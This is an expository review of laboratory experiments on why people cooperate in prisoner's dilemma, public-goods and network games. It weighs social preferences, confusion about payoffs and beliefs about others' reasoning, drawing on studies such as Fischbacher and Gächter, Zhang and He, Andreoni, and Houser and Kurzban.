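# Social preferences, misunderstanding and beliefs about others' reasoning as causes of cooperation in laboratory network games

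## The games and the rival explanations of a cooperative choice

Experimental economists study cooperation by having people play games with simple rules in a laboratory and paying them according to what they and the other players choose. In many of these games, a player can take a small loss that brings the others a larger gain. A selfish player who understands the rules would refuse, yet real players often accept the loss. In other games, even selfish players have a reason to cooperate if they think ahead, but real players sometimes fail to cooperate.

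Researchers have proposed three broad explanations for cooperation. People may care about what others earn, misunderstand the game, or act on a belief about how the others will play. Decades of experiments have not settled the matter, and Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko write that it is still unclear what determines cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest of these games.

### The prisoner's dilemma

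In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays T instead of R, and if the other defects, it pays P instead of S. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that pays best whatever the others do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing his or her own choice alone. But both players would rather have R than P. A player can see that defection is dominant without guessing what the other will do, and needs to know only his or her own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points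 out.

Now suppose the same two people play the game ten times and both know that round ten is the last. In round ten, cooperating can't affect later rounds, so both defect. In round nine, both expect defection in round ten whatever they do, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. It requires each player to believe that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on. If one player has even a slight doubt and thinks the other might cooperate for a while, cooperating in the early rounds can be more profitable than defecting.

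Since the first experiments, researchers have doubted whether people reason this way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play one hundred rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash commented on a draft of their report that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred-move game. Economists now use the term bounded reasoning for the ability to think through only a limited number of steps of a strategic problem.

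### The public-goods game

The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment E and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the account by M and divides the result equally among all N players, whether or not they contributed. If G stands for the total of all contributions, player i earns

πᵢ = E − gᵢ + (M/N) × G

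This version is linear because each contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns M/N to that owner, however many tokens were contributed before it. When M is between 1 and N, the owner loses on every contributed token while the group as a whole gains.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four. Every player had 50 tokens a round. A token kept was worth one cent to its owner, and a token given was worth half a cent to each of the four members. One player's earnings in a round look like this:

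| | The other three give nothing | The other three give all 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her 50 tokens | 50 cents | 125 cents |
| She gives her 50 tokens | 25 cents | 100 cents |

Giving everything costs her 25 cents in both columns, and it would cost the same for any contributions by the others between those two extremes. Giving nothing is her dominant strategy. If all four players give nothing, each ends the round with 50 cents, whereas each would have a dollar if all four gave everything. Each token given reduces the giver's earnings by half a cent and raises the combined earnings of the other three by a cent and a half. The four amounts in the table, 125, 100, 50 and 25 cents, follow the payoff order of the prisoner's dilemma.

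People in laboratories do not play this way. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, gathered results from 237 linear public-goods games with 17,940 participants. Average contributions started at 49% of the endowment and fell by about 2.4 percentage points a round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) wrote in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that the facts were clear but their explanation was not. A good explanation has to cover both the high start and the decline.

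### Games on networks

In the game above, everybody benefits from everybody's tokens. Many goods benefit only the provider and the provider's neighbours, and these are called local public goods. *Networks in the laboratory*, a survey by Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015), gives the example of a well-kept garden, which pleases the people next door. *Theory and Experiments on a Local Public Goods Game* (Zhang and He, 2021) gives the example of a farmer who gets rid of pests, which helps only the adjoining farms.

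A network is a set of players together with a set of links, each joining two of them. Two players with a link between them are neighbours, and a player's degree is the number of links he or she has. In a network game this map of links determines whose choices affect whose payoffs. Three shapes come up again and again:

- In a triangle, three players each have a link to the other two. Everyone has degree 2, and any player's two neighbours are also neighbours of each other.
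- In a ring, the players stand in a circle and each has a link to the person on either side. Everyone again has degree 2, but with more than four players a player's two neighbours have only that player in common.
- In a star, one player at the centre has a link to everyone else, and the others have a link to the centre only. With four players the centre has degree 3 and the rest have degree 1.

A network's shape can affect the reasons to cooperate even when the selfish choice stays the same. Suppose a token returns half a cent to each person who benefits, as in Houser and Kurzban's game, but benefits only its giver and the giver's neighbours. It then creates one and a half cents in total in a triangle or a ring. In a four-player star, it creates two cents if the centre gives it, but only one cent, which is what it cost, if a player at the edge does. A selfish player gives nothing in any of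 these positions. Someone who wants to raise total earnings has a good reason to give at the centre of the star but none at the edge.

In some local public goods games, selfish players can do best by contributing. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, analysed a game in which every network has an equilibrium where some players contribute and others free ride on them, so a contribution can be purely self-interested. Zhang and He used a game in which the cost of contributing rises with the square of the amount, so a selfish player does best by giving a fixed positive amount, regardless of position. A practical advantage of this game is that a selfish player who makes a careless mistake can give either too much or too little. In the linear game, the selfish choice is zero, so such a player can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity.

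In some network games players can also cut links. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (Gallo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a player who refuses a favour loses the link to the person who asked, and that loss can make other links no longer worth keeping. On some networks, selfish players who foresee the whole chain of losses will do the favour. Players who cooperate in such a game may therefore be reasoning better than those who refuse, the reverse of what one would suspect in the public-goods game.

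How networks affect cooperation is hard to study outside the laboratory because people mostly choose their own friends and business partners. If a helpful person has many links, her helpfulness may have attracted them or resulted from them. An experimenter can assign people to network positions at random and then change the network.

### What could lie behind one contribution

Suppose a player in Houser and Kurzban's game gives 20 of her 50 tokens. This costs her 10 cents and gives each of three strangers 10 cents. The data contain only the number of tokens she gave, which several quite different states of mind could have produced.

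A player who cooperates may have social preferences, meaning she cares about other people's payoffs, or how payoffs are distributed, as well as her own. Social preferences cover several motives. In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty (2023) separates caring about others from a sense of duty to cooperate and from a preference for outcomes that are efficient for the group. The player may also be a conditional cooperator, who contributes more when others contribute more.

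A player may also cooperate because she is confused. A player's strategic understanding is her own grasp of how everyone's choices lead to payoffs and of what others will do in response. Confusion is a lack of that understanding that leads her to make a choice that doesn't serve her aims. She might think, for instance, that contributing tokens to the group account pays her more than keeping them. One of Houser and Kurzban's participants said afterwards, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange", but in that game no token could earn a player more in the group exchange than it would if she kept it.

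In a single round of the linear game, a player's beliefs about the others cannot explain her contribution on their own. Giving nothing is dominant, so a selfish player who understands the payoffs gives nothing, whatever she expects the others to give. Beliefs affect her contribution only in combination with something else, such as a preference for conditional cooperation, which leads her to give a lot if she expects a lot from others. Fischbacher and Gächter measure preferences and beliefs separately. They ask each person how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution of the others, and what average he or she expects. Two people with the same preferences can give different amounts because they expect different contributions from others.

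Beliefs about the future can also lead a selfish player to cooperate in a repeated game, because she may expect her giving today to keep the others giving tomorrow. She may expect this because she thinks the others are kind, or at least that they will return kindness. Or she may think they are not very good at strategic reasoning, so they will not reason backward from the last round and will go on cooperating until late in the game. This second kind of expectation is a belief about others' limits, meaning what a player expects others to do because she thinks their reasoning is bounded.

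Experiments often do not separate the belief that an opponent is altruistic from the belief that the opponent is irrational. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) tested whether people cooperate to build a reputation by manipulating their belief that the opponent was "irrational or altruistic". The responses strongly supported the reputation theory, which does not need to distinguish the two because either kind of opponent makes early cooperation worthwhile. The distinction does matter for studying what people believe about each other, because a kind opponent and one who cannot plan ahead will behave differently once the game changes.

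A player's doubts about others' reasoning are also easy to mistake for her own confusion. She can answer every comprehension question correctly and still cooperate, or refuse to, because she doubts that her neighbours could answer them. Such doubts may be wrong. Wolff (2017) found that many participants in public-goods games, even experienced ones, predict others' behaviour poorly, and took this as a reason to use level-k models, in which players reason only a few steps ahead.

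Different people may cooperate for different reasons, and one person may have more than one. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) compared one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas and concluded that neither altruism nor reputation building alone explained their results. People cooperated in one-shot games, where a reputation is useless, and altruism could not explain how they played the repeated games.

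### Why the cause matters

Houser and Kurzban note that experiments designed to test theories of generosity are hard to interpret if confusion produces much of the giving. The cause of cooperation also matters for policy. Burton-Chellew and West argue that if people are altruistic but dislike unfair outcomes, a government can encourage cooperation by cultivating optimism about how much others cooperate. Incentives should work better if people are mostly self-interested.

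The explanations also lead to different predictions about how players respond to changes in the game. Better instructions should reduce contributions that come from misreading the payoffs, but not those of an altruist who already understood them. A player who cooperates because she doubts the others' reasoning might also change her behaviour, but only if she knows that the others have read the better instructions and thinks they understood them.

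A decline in cooperation as players gain experience does not show which explanation is right, because all three predict it. Confused players should give less as they learn what giving costs them, conditional cooperators should give less as they meet people who contribute less than they had hoped, and players who come to grasp backward induction should stop cooperating earlier. The details of the decline might help distinguish the first two explanations. It should be faster in games where a player can easily see how her own choice affects her own earnings if confusion is the cause, and it should depend on who is in the group if conditional cooperation is. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe the earlier evidence on whether cooperation decreases with experience as inconclusive.

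Changing partners every round most directly tests the reputation explanation. A selfish player who gives to keep others giving has much less reason to do so if she will face new people next round. Confusion about the payoffs should not depend on who the partners are, and neither should a general concern for strangers. Conditional cooperators might give less, depending on whether they expect less of people they will not meet again. Early results conflicted. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, found higher contributions when groups changed every round, whereas a 1996 experiment by Rachel Croson found higher contributions when groups stayed together. Andreoni and Croson (2008) note that both experiments had a surprise restart after ten rounds, and that in both the restart had a bigger effect on groups that stayed together. Contributions rose again after Andreoni's restart, which is hard to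 explain if people had simply learned not to give.

The most drastic change is to replace the partners with computer opponents, programmed players whose earnings go to no one, so that cooperating benefits no other person. Experimenters have done this in public-goods games and in games on networks. The questions are how much of the cooperation in these games comes from each of three causes (concern for others, misunderstanding, and beliefs about how others reason) and whether experiments with small groups of players who influence one another can separate these causes.

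## The case that people cooperate because they care about others

Economists who explain cooperation by social preferences usually keep the assumption that players reason correctly and change only the assumption about what players want. Fehr and Schmidt do this in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted one simple model to explain why people cooperate in some experiments and behave almost entirely selfishly in others, such as competitive markets, so they assumed that some people are selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes.

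### Two ways of caring about others

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, player i belongs to a group of n people who earn π₁ to πₙ in money. Her utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − [αᵢ/(n−1)] × Σⱼ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n−1)] × Σⱼ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of her, and the second how far they are behind. So α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, and they set no upper limit on α. In a two-person game, a player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other player.

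A dislike of inequality can make someone a conditional cooperator. In Houser and Kurzban's public-goods game, if the other three players give all their tokens, each token a player gives costs her half a cent and reduces her lead over each of them by one cent. She gives if her β (her dislike of being ahead) is above 0.5. If the others give nothing, her first token would put her behind all three, so she keeps everything.

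Now suppose one of the other three is selfish and gives nothing, while our player and the remaining two give equal amounts. If she gives one token less, she gains half a cent, narrows her gap with the free rider by one cent and moves one cent ahead of the other two. Her utility changes by 0.5 + α/3 − 2β/3, which is positive for every α and β the model allows. The other two have the same reason to give less, so contributions fall to zero. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that under certain conditions a single selfish player can stop everyone from contributing, even if the others care a lot about equity. Low contributions therefore don't prove that most people are selfish.

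Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), tested such models with a range of simple games. They found that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences between payoffs. People also reciprocated, becoming less willing to make sacrifices for others who would not make sacrifices themselves.

For two players, and leaving reciprocity aside, one formula covers both kinds of concern:

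U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w can take one value when the player earns more than the other person and another when she earns less. Someone who dislikes inequality has a positive w when ahead and a negative w when behind. Someone who wants to raise total welfare has a positive w in both cases. The two theories therefore give w different signs only when the player is behind.

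They make different predictions in the public-goods game. Suppose our player puts a weight of λ on each of the other three members' payoffs and 1 − 3λ on her own. Each token she gives then changes her utility by 3λ − 0.5 cents. Whatever the others do, she gives everything if λ is above one sixth and nothing if it is below, so a pure concern for total welfare doesn't make her a conditional cooperator.

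### Measuring conditional cooperation

In 2001 Fischbacher, Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to identify conditional cooperators. It is a version of the strategy method, in which players state a choice for every possible choice by the others. Fischbacher and Gächter later used it with 140 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token put in the common account returned 0.4 to every member of the group.

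Each student first chose an ordinary contribution. She then filled in a table with 21 rows, entering how much she would give for each average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. One member of each group was then selected at random. The other three gave their ordinary contributions, and the selected member gave the amount in her table for their average, so any row could cost her real money. The students knew they would play only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation. They also did not need to guess what the others would give when filling in the table, because each row specified the others' average.

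A selfish player who understands this game should enter zero in every row, and 23% of the students did so. Another 55% were conditional cooperators, and 12% gave more as the others gave more up to a point, then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted none of these types. All the students had correctly answered ten questions about the game before it began, and Fischbacher and Gächter thought it safe to assume that they understood it. Critics, however, doubt that the tables measure preferences.

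The tables only partly fit Fehr and Schmidt's formula. In this game the formula implies that a player facing three others who contribute equal amounts either matches them exactly, if her β is above 0.6, or gives nothing. Thirty-two students gave nothing in every row, and 13 matched exactly in every row. Many of the rest gave more when the others did, but raised their contributions by less than the others had.

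Fischbacher and Gächter used this partial matching to explain why contributions decline. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Before seeing each round's results, they guessed what the others would give, and they earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Half of the sessions began with these ten rounds and half with the table, and the order had no detectable effect on the tables.

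Beliefs followed a simple rule. A student's expectation was roughly 0.57 times her previous expectation plus 0.42 times what the others had just given. The two weights add up to almost 1, so students who saw their expectations confirmed would go on expecting about the same. The decline had to come from how they responded to their beliefs. On average, the tables implied

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

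Suppose everyone starts at 8 tokens, expects the others to repeat their last contribution and follows this average schedule. Contributions fall to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8, and eventually settle at about 1.7. They fall even though nobody is a free rider, because each person gives less than she expects from the others, who then lower their expectations.

Real contributions fell more slowly because people updated their beliefs only partly. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions stayed stable when players gave exactly what they expected others to give, even with the belief rule estimated from the experiment. When players instead followed the students' own tables, the decline was close to the real one. Giving every player the average table produced nearly the same decline, except that contributions stopped falling near the end. So differences between people mattered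 little, and free riders only sped up a decline that would have happened without them.

This is good evidence that partial matching can produce the decline, but weaker evidence that the tables explain what each person did. If students had followed their tables exactly, a one-token rise in predicted contribution would have gone with a one-token rise in actual contribution. The estimated rise was only 0.24 tokens, or 0.44 without the students who fitted no type. Students' stated beliefs also had a separate effect, and students contributed more in the ten rounds than their tables predicted. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have given extra to raise others' expectations and contributions, which is a strategic motive. The simulation that tracked the data also used weights estimated from the same ten rounds, so its close fit is not an independent test.

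### Caring about one's neighbours

Zhang and He extended both theories to networks by assuming that players care only about their neighbours. In their inequality-aversion model, a player compares her earnings with those of each neighbour, and Fehr and Schmidt's sums leave out everyone else. They also drop the division by n − 1. Their welfare model gives a player with k neighbours the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − λk) × πᵢ + λ × (sum of her neighbours' payoffs)

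This is a simplified version of Charness and Rabin's model, without its extra weight on the lowest payoff.

In Zhang and He's game, a player who contributes xᵢ earns

πᵢ = d × (xᵢ + sum of her neighbours' contributions) − xᵢ²/2

One more unit from her changes her own payoff by d − xᵢ and raises each neighbour's payoff by d. A selfish player therefore stops at d. A player who cares about welfare stops where the weighted gains and losses cancel out:

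(1 − λk)(d − x) + λkd = 0

which gives

x = d/(1 − λk)

Suppose d is 10 and λ is 0.1. A player at the edge of a four-person star has one neighbour and contributes 10/0.9, or 11.1. The player at the centre contributes more, 10/0.7 or 14.3, because she has three neighbours and each unit she gives benefits more people.

Inequality aversion also predicts a high contribution from the centre, but for a different reason. The centre benefits from three neighbours' contributions, so she will usually earn more than they do. If she dislikes being ahead, she gives d/(1 − 3β), which is more than d. An edge player who dislikes being behind gives d/(1 + α), which is less than d. Edge players' contributions can therefore distinguish the two theories.

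Zhang and He chose a game with a dominant strategy, d, so that a selfish player would face no risk and have no need to work out what the others would do. They reasoned that any remaining departure from d "should be attributed to the concern for others' profits". Participants also had to answer every quiz question correctly before playing.

Zhang and He ran the first experiment in September 2020 with 140 participants, mostly students at a public university in China. All the networks had four players. Sixty participants played in stars, 40 in rings and 40 in complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else. They played 20 rounds with changing partners, and those in stars stayed at either the centre or the edge throughout. After each round, participants saw their own and their neighbours' earnings. Zhang and He then recruited another 100 people to play in stars and rings with d raised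 from 10 to 30. The table gives the average contribution and the average estimated weight λ for each position.

| Position | Neighbours | Contribution, d = 10 | λ, d = 10 | Contribution, d = 30 | λ, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of star | 3 | 16.97 | 0.128 | 36.16 | 0.060 |
| Edge of star | 1 | 11.86 | 0.142 | 32.21 | 0.072 |
| Ring | 2 | 11.41 | 0.055 | 29.33 | 0.029 |
| Complete network | 3 | 13.81 | 0.081 | not run | not run |

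With d at 10, average contributions were significantly above the selfish amount in every position. In the star, the centre player earned an average of 357 units a round and edge players earned 204, yet edge players still gave more than 10. This contradicts inequality aversion and fits a concern for welfare. In rings and complete networks, people who had earned less than all their neighbours gave less in the next round, as inequality aversion would suggest, but their average contribution was still above 10. Zhang and He conclude that people in these games care about both inequality and welfare, but mainly about welfare.

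With d at 30, edge players again gave significantly more than the selfish amount. Centre players also gave more, but the difference was only weakly significant, and in the ring the average was indistinguishable from 30. The estimated weights roughly halved everywhere. Zhang and He explain this by suggesting that people care more about themselves when the stakes are higher.

The comparison between centre and edge is the best evidence for Zhang and He's view, because there is no obvious reason for simple mistakes to be larger at the centre. But their welfare formula is worse at predicting differences between networks. It implies that a player in a ring, who has two neighbours, should give more than a player at the edge of a star, who has one, but in both experiments the ring player gave less. The centre player in the star also gave more than players in the complete network, even though they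 have the same number of neighbours. Zhang and He suggest that the centre player feels a special social responsibility, which may be true but isn't part of their model.

The effect of raising d is harder to reconcile with a fixed concern for neighbours. Contributing e units more than the selfish amount reduces the giver's payoff by e²/2, whatever d is, and brings each neighbour d × e. Tripling d therefore triples the neighbours' gain without reducing the giver's payoff any further, so a player with a constant λ should exceed the selfish amount by three times as much. At the centre, the excess was about 7 units with the low return and 6 with the high one. At the edge, it was about 2 units with both. The excess may have stayed roughly constant because participants became more selfish by just enough to offset the higher return, or because they contributed a little too much out of habit or miscalculation.

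A dominant strategy makes the selfish choice easier to find, but participants can still miss it. Zhang and He's instructions showed how to calculate earnings from given contributions, and someone can do that correctly without noticing that 30 is the most profitable amount. Errors also would not necessarily average out to the selfish amount. Participants in the high-return star could contribute anything up to 75, so a person choosing at random would give 37.5 on average, which is more than the selfish amount. Small errors also reduced earnings only slightly. In the low-return game, an edge player who gave 11.86 instead of 10 lost less than 2 units out of about 200.

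Someone who mistook her neighbours' gains for her own would even give more at the centre of the network than at the edge, just as an altruist would. Zhang and He's statistical comparison of the models cannot rule out this misunderstanding. They estimated a separate λ for each person, but each person's number of neighbours and return stayed the same for all 20 rounds, so each λ is little more than that person's typical contribution in another form. A person who gave 14 every round through a misunderstanding would get the same λ as one in the same position who gave 14 out of kindness. The welfare model fits better than the selfish one, but this mainly shows that people persistently gave more than the selfish amount, not why they did so.

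### Choosing among several equilibria

Social preferences can matter in another way when a game has more than one equilibrium for selfish players. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Social preferences on networks*, examined this in Bramoullé and Kranton's game, where some players contribute and others free ride on them. In the version used in their experiment at Utrecht University, a selfish player wants a total of 12 units from herself and her neighbours, and gives only enough to make up any shortfall.

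In a four-player star this leaves two equilibria for selfish players:

| Who contributes | Centre's earnings | Each edge player's earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre gives 12 | 144 | 204 | 756 |
| Each edge player gives 12 | 232 | 144 | 664 |

Suppose the centre is giving 12 and dislikes earning less than her neighbours, so she cuts her contribution a little. Each edge player now has less than 12 and makes up the difference. The centre benefits from all three increases, so she can cut again, and this continues until she gives nothing. An edge player who is unhappy with that equilibrium can't do the same. If she cuts her contribution, the centre still receives far more than 12 from the other two and has no reason to contribute.

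The centre has this advantage because everyone who contributes to an edge player's supply also contributes to hers. Rezaei and colleagues call such neighbourhoods nested. In a ring of four, the player opposite her contributes to her neighbours' supply but not to hers, and social preferences generally leave all the equilibria in place. Whether social preferences remove equilibria also depends on which people are in which positions. A strongly altruistic centre, for example, might be content to go on supplying everyone else.

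Even a very weak dislike of being behind can rule out the equilibrium in which the centre contributes. Social preferences may then strongly affect who gives while barely changing how much people give. In the star, they favour the centre, who is already in the best position. The gap between the centre and the others grows from 60 points to 88, so a dislike of inequality can make the outcome more unequal. Total earnings also fall by 92.

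The experiment, run in June 2008, had 120 participants. Each played 28 paid rounds on seven networks, with new partners and positions every round. During a round, they could change their contributions continuously while watching everyone's contributions and earnings. Each round stopped at a random moment between 30 and 90 seconds, and only the contributions at that moment counted.

In the star network, 15.8% of groups finished exactly at the equilibrium in which the edge players contribute, and none at the one in which the centre does. Among pairs, 32.1% split the 12 units equally and 8.8% split them unequally. But in the complete network, one group of 120 split the 12 units equally and 25 split them unequally. Rezaei and colleagues found no sign that social preferences made earnings more equal or raised the total above what selfish players would achieve.

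They then estimated each participant's preferences and checked whether groups whose preferences suited their positions coordinated better. Pairs with suitable preferences were at the exact equal split in 40.1% of the moments that could have counted for payment, against 22.7% for other pairs. In stars whose members had at most moderate social preferences, the corresponding figures for the predicted equilibrium were 15.7% and 7.3%. Groups with suitable preferences also settled on their final contributions sooner.

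Rezaei and colleagues estimated these preferences from choices in the same game, so a pair that settles on an equal split for some other reason will also make choices that look like a dislike of inequality. They argue that mistakes in classifying people would only weaken the relationship they found, but that is true of random mistakes and not necessarily of this kind. Using all 28 rounds with changing partners reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

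Models without social preferences can predict the same equilibria. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of selfish play make much the same predictions for star-like networks. Their own comparison shows that a model of selfish players who make small random errors also selects the equal split in pairs. But such a model does not explain why people with particular social preferences should reach that split more often, so the case for social preferences here depends heavily on whether the estimates really measure those preferences.

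## The case that people cooperate because they misunderstand the game

In the linear public-goods game, a selfish player who makes a mistake can only give too much, so experimenters may be counting errors as cooperation. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) was the first systematic attempt to measure how often this happens. Earlier experiments tested for kindness by adding something that should encourage it, such as a chance to talk beforehand. Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness and measured how much giving remained.

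### Paying people by rank

Andreoni's participants played ten rounds in groups of five, with new partners every round. Each person received 60 tokens a round, and the returns were the same as in Houser and Kurzban's later game. In the Rank condition, earnings from the game only determined each person's rank in the group. The highest earner received 95 cents in cash, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents. Giving nothing was still the way to come first, but the five payments always added up to four dollars, so giving could not make the group richer. Andreoni attributed whatever people gave in this condition to confusion.

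Unlike players of the ordinary game, players in the Rank condition also learned their rank after each round. This information might change behaviour by itself, so Andreoni added a condition called RegRank, in which people saw their rank but were paid as in the ordinary game. Forty students played in each condition.

| Condition | Cash payment | Players see their rank | Average contribution | People giving something |
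|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Own earnings | No | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| RegRank | Own earnings | Yes | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Rank | Fixed prizes by rank | Yes | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni measured cooperation by how many people gave, rather than how many tokens they gave. He attributed giving in the Rank condition to confusion, and the additional givers in RegRank to kindness. The further increase from RegRank to the ordinary game could be due to either, because seeing one's rank might clear up a misunderstanding or might distract people from helping one another. On average over the ten rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of the cooperation in the ordinary game and kindness for 43%, while 23% could have been either. Andreoni summarized this as roughly half kindness and half confusion.

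Counting tokens gives a much less definite answer. The same subtractions attribute 28% of the tokens to confusion and 23% to kindness, and leave 48% that could be either. Simply showing people their rank cut contributions by almost half, but the experiment can't show why.

The Rank condition is also an imperfect measure of confusion. A player who gives in it still helps the other four earn more at her own expense. One participant gave nothing in the first half and then gave everything to "give others a chance", which Andreoni's method counts as confusion. Payment by rank also makes the game more complicated, which may confuse people who would have understood the ordinary version. But a ranking makes it obvious that givers fall behind, so people in the ordinary game may have been more confused than those in the Rank condition.

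The share of cooperation that Andreoni attributed to confusion fell from 81% in round one to 14% in round ten. The share he attributed to kindness rose from 31% to 60% by round five and then fell unevenly. He suggested that people first learn that giving costs them money, then try to cooperate anyway, and give up when others don't reciprocate. A questionnaire after the game supports part of this account. In each condition, 38 of the 40 participants identified the most profitable choice, yet 22 of the 40 in the ordinary game had given something in round ten. But being asked directly may have led some participants to work out what they had overlooked while playing, so fewer may have understood the game at the time.

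### Replacing the partners with computers

Houser and Kurzban had 20 people play the ordinary game in groups of four and, for a direct comparison, had 32 others play it with three computer opponents each. They told these 32 that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and announced the computers' total before each round. The computers contributed as much per player as the human groups had on average in the same round.

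People gave 52.8% of their tokens in the human groups and 28.6% when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban attributed all giving to computers to confusion, and concluded that confusion accounted for 54% of contributions in the human groups. They acknowledged that people might also give to computers because they want to save the experimenter money, want to avoid looking greedy, or don't believe the instructions.

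Houser and Kurzban's account of the decline is less convincing. They concluded that reductions in confusion could explain the whole decline in the human groups. But over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% of the endowment with computers and only from 62% to 51% in the human groups. If confusion was the same in both conditions, the remaining contributions, which they attribute to social motives, must have risen from 16% of the endowment in round one to 37% in round ten. People may have become kinder as they came to understand the game, as they seemed to in the first half of Andreoni's experiment. Participants may also have learned faster with computers, because they knew what the computers would give before they chose. Houser and Kurzban say that this could have made the incentives easier to see, which would make their estimate of confusion too low. The study also had only five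 human groups, whose contributions fell unusually little.

Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, found no such decline in confusion. In their experiment, which Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) describe in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, 80 people played in human groups, and each had a "twin" among 80 others who played with computers. Each twin played with three computers that repeated, round by round, the choices of the other person's three partners. The twins saw the same contributions at the same point in each round, and differed only in knowing that their partners were computers. Each twin also had a sealed envelope containing the computers' choices, which she could open afterwards to check that they had been fixed in advance.

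People gave 32.5% of their endowment in the human groups and 16.8% with computers, so by this measure too, confusion accounts for about half of all giving. After 25 rounds, people were still giving the computers 10%. Giving to computers fell over time mainly because the computers, which were repeating human choices, also gave less. Ferraro and Vossler concluded that confused players copy others' contributions because they take them as a hint about what pays best.

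This copying makes conditional cooperation harder to interpret. In a focus group after the experiment, only a quarter of participants had worked out from the instructions that giving nothing pays best. Many described the game as one in which giving everything pays best if everyone else does the same, but is risky because the others might not. A selfish person who believed this would give more when she expected more from others, and so would fill in Fischbacher and Gächter's table just as a conditional cooperator does.

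Confusion can even produce a pattern of contributions that closely resembles altruism. Cotten and colleagues repeated an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Laury in which people make ten separate decisions, with different group sizes and different returns to themselves and to others. An altruist should give more when each token brings others a larger gain or benefits more people. Judging by how their contributions varied, participants with human partners were willing to give up between 5 and 15 cents to raise someone else's earnings by a dollar, and participants with computer opponents appeared willing to give up between 4 and 16 cents to raise a computer's "earnings" by the same amount. When the return on each token doubled, contributions rose by 4.7 tokens out of 25 with humans and by 5.0 with computers.

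With only 53 participants, these estimates are imprecise. But they show how someone who understands little of the game can react to each change in the numbers as if it were meant to matter, and so appear to care about others. The weights that Zhang and He estimated from contributions in networks could reflect the same misunderstanding.

Cotten and colleagues found a similar problem when they reanalysed a one-round game that Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe had run at Cornell University. Women gave 92 cents more than men when their partners were human and $1.24 more when their partners were computers. An experimenter who saw only the first difference might have taken it for greater generosity.

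### Conditional cooperation with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people fill in tables like Fischbacher and Gächter's for computer opponents. People divided into the same types as they do with human partners, including many conditional cooperators, who gave more when the computers gave more. Conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

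A larger set of experiments followed. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill in one table for human partners and another for computers. With humans, 76% were conditional cooperators, and with computers 69% were. The same person often fell into the same type twice:

| With humans | With computers | Share of people |
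|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | 65% |
| Conditional cooperator | Free rider | 7% |
| Free rider | Free rider | 9% |
| Any other combination | | 19% |

Only the 7% in the second row behaved exactly as expected of someone who understands the game and cares about fairness to people. About six in seven of those who cooperated conditionally with humans also did so with computers.

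Some participants filled in the human table first and others the computer table, so comparing only their first tables shows how they answered before they had anything to repeat. Conditional cooperators made up 74% of those who began with humans and 73% of those who began with computers. The average contributions in these first tables differed a little more, at 7.1 with humans and 6.0 with computers.

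These types are coarse, though, because they depend only on whether a person's contributions rise with the others'. Someone who gives a lot to people and a little to computers can be classed as a conditional cooperator with both, so the 65% may include people who care about others and are also confused. The result is much stronger evidence against the idea that an upward-sloping table proves a social preference than against the idea that such preferences exist.

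*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) examines the decline in contributions over repeated rounds. Players normally learn both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. To separate the two, the study had 616 participants play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. In some groups, players saw only the others' contributions after each round. In other groups, they saw only their own earnings, both, or neither.

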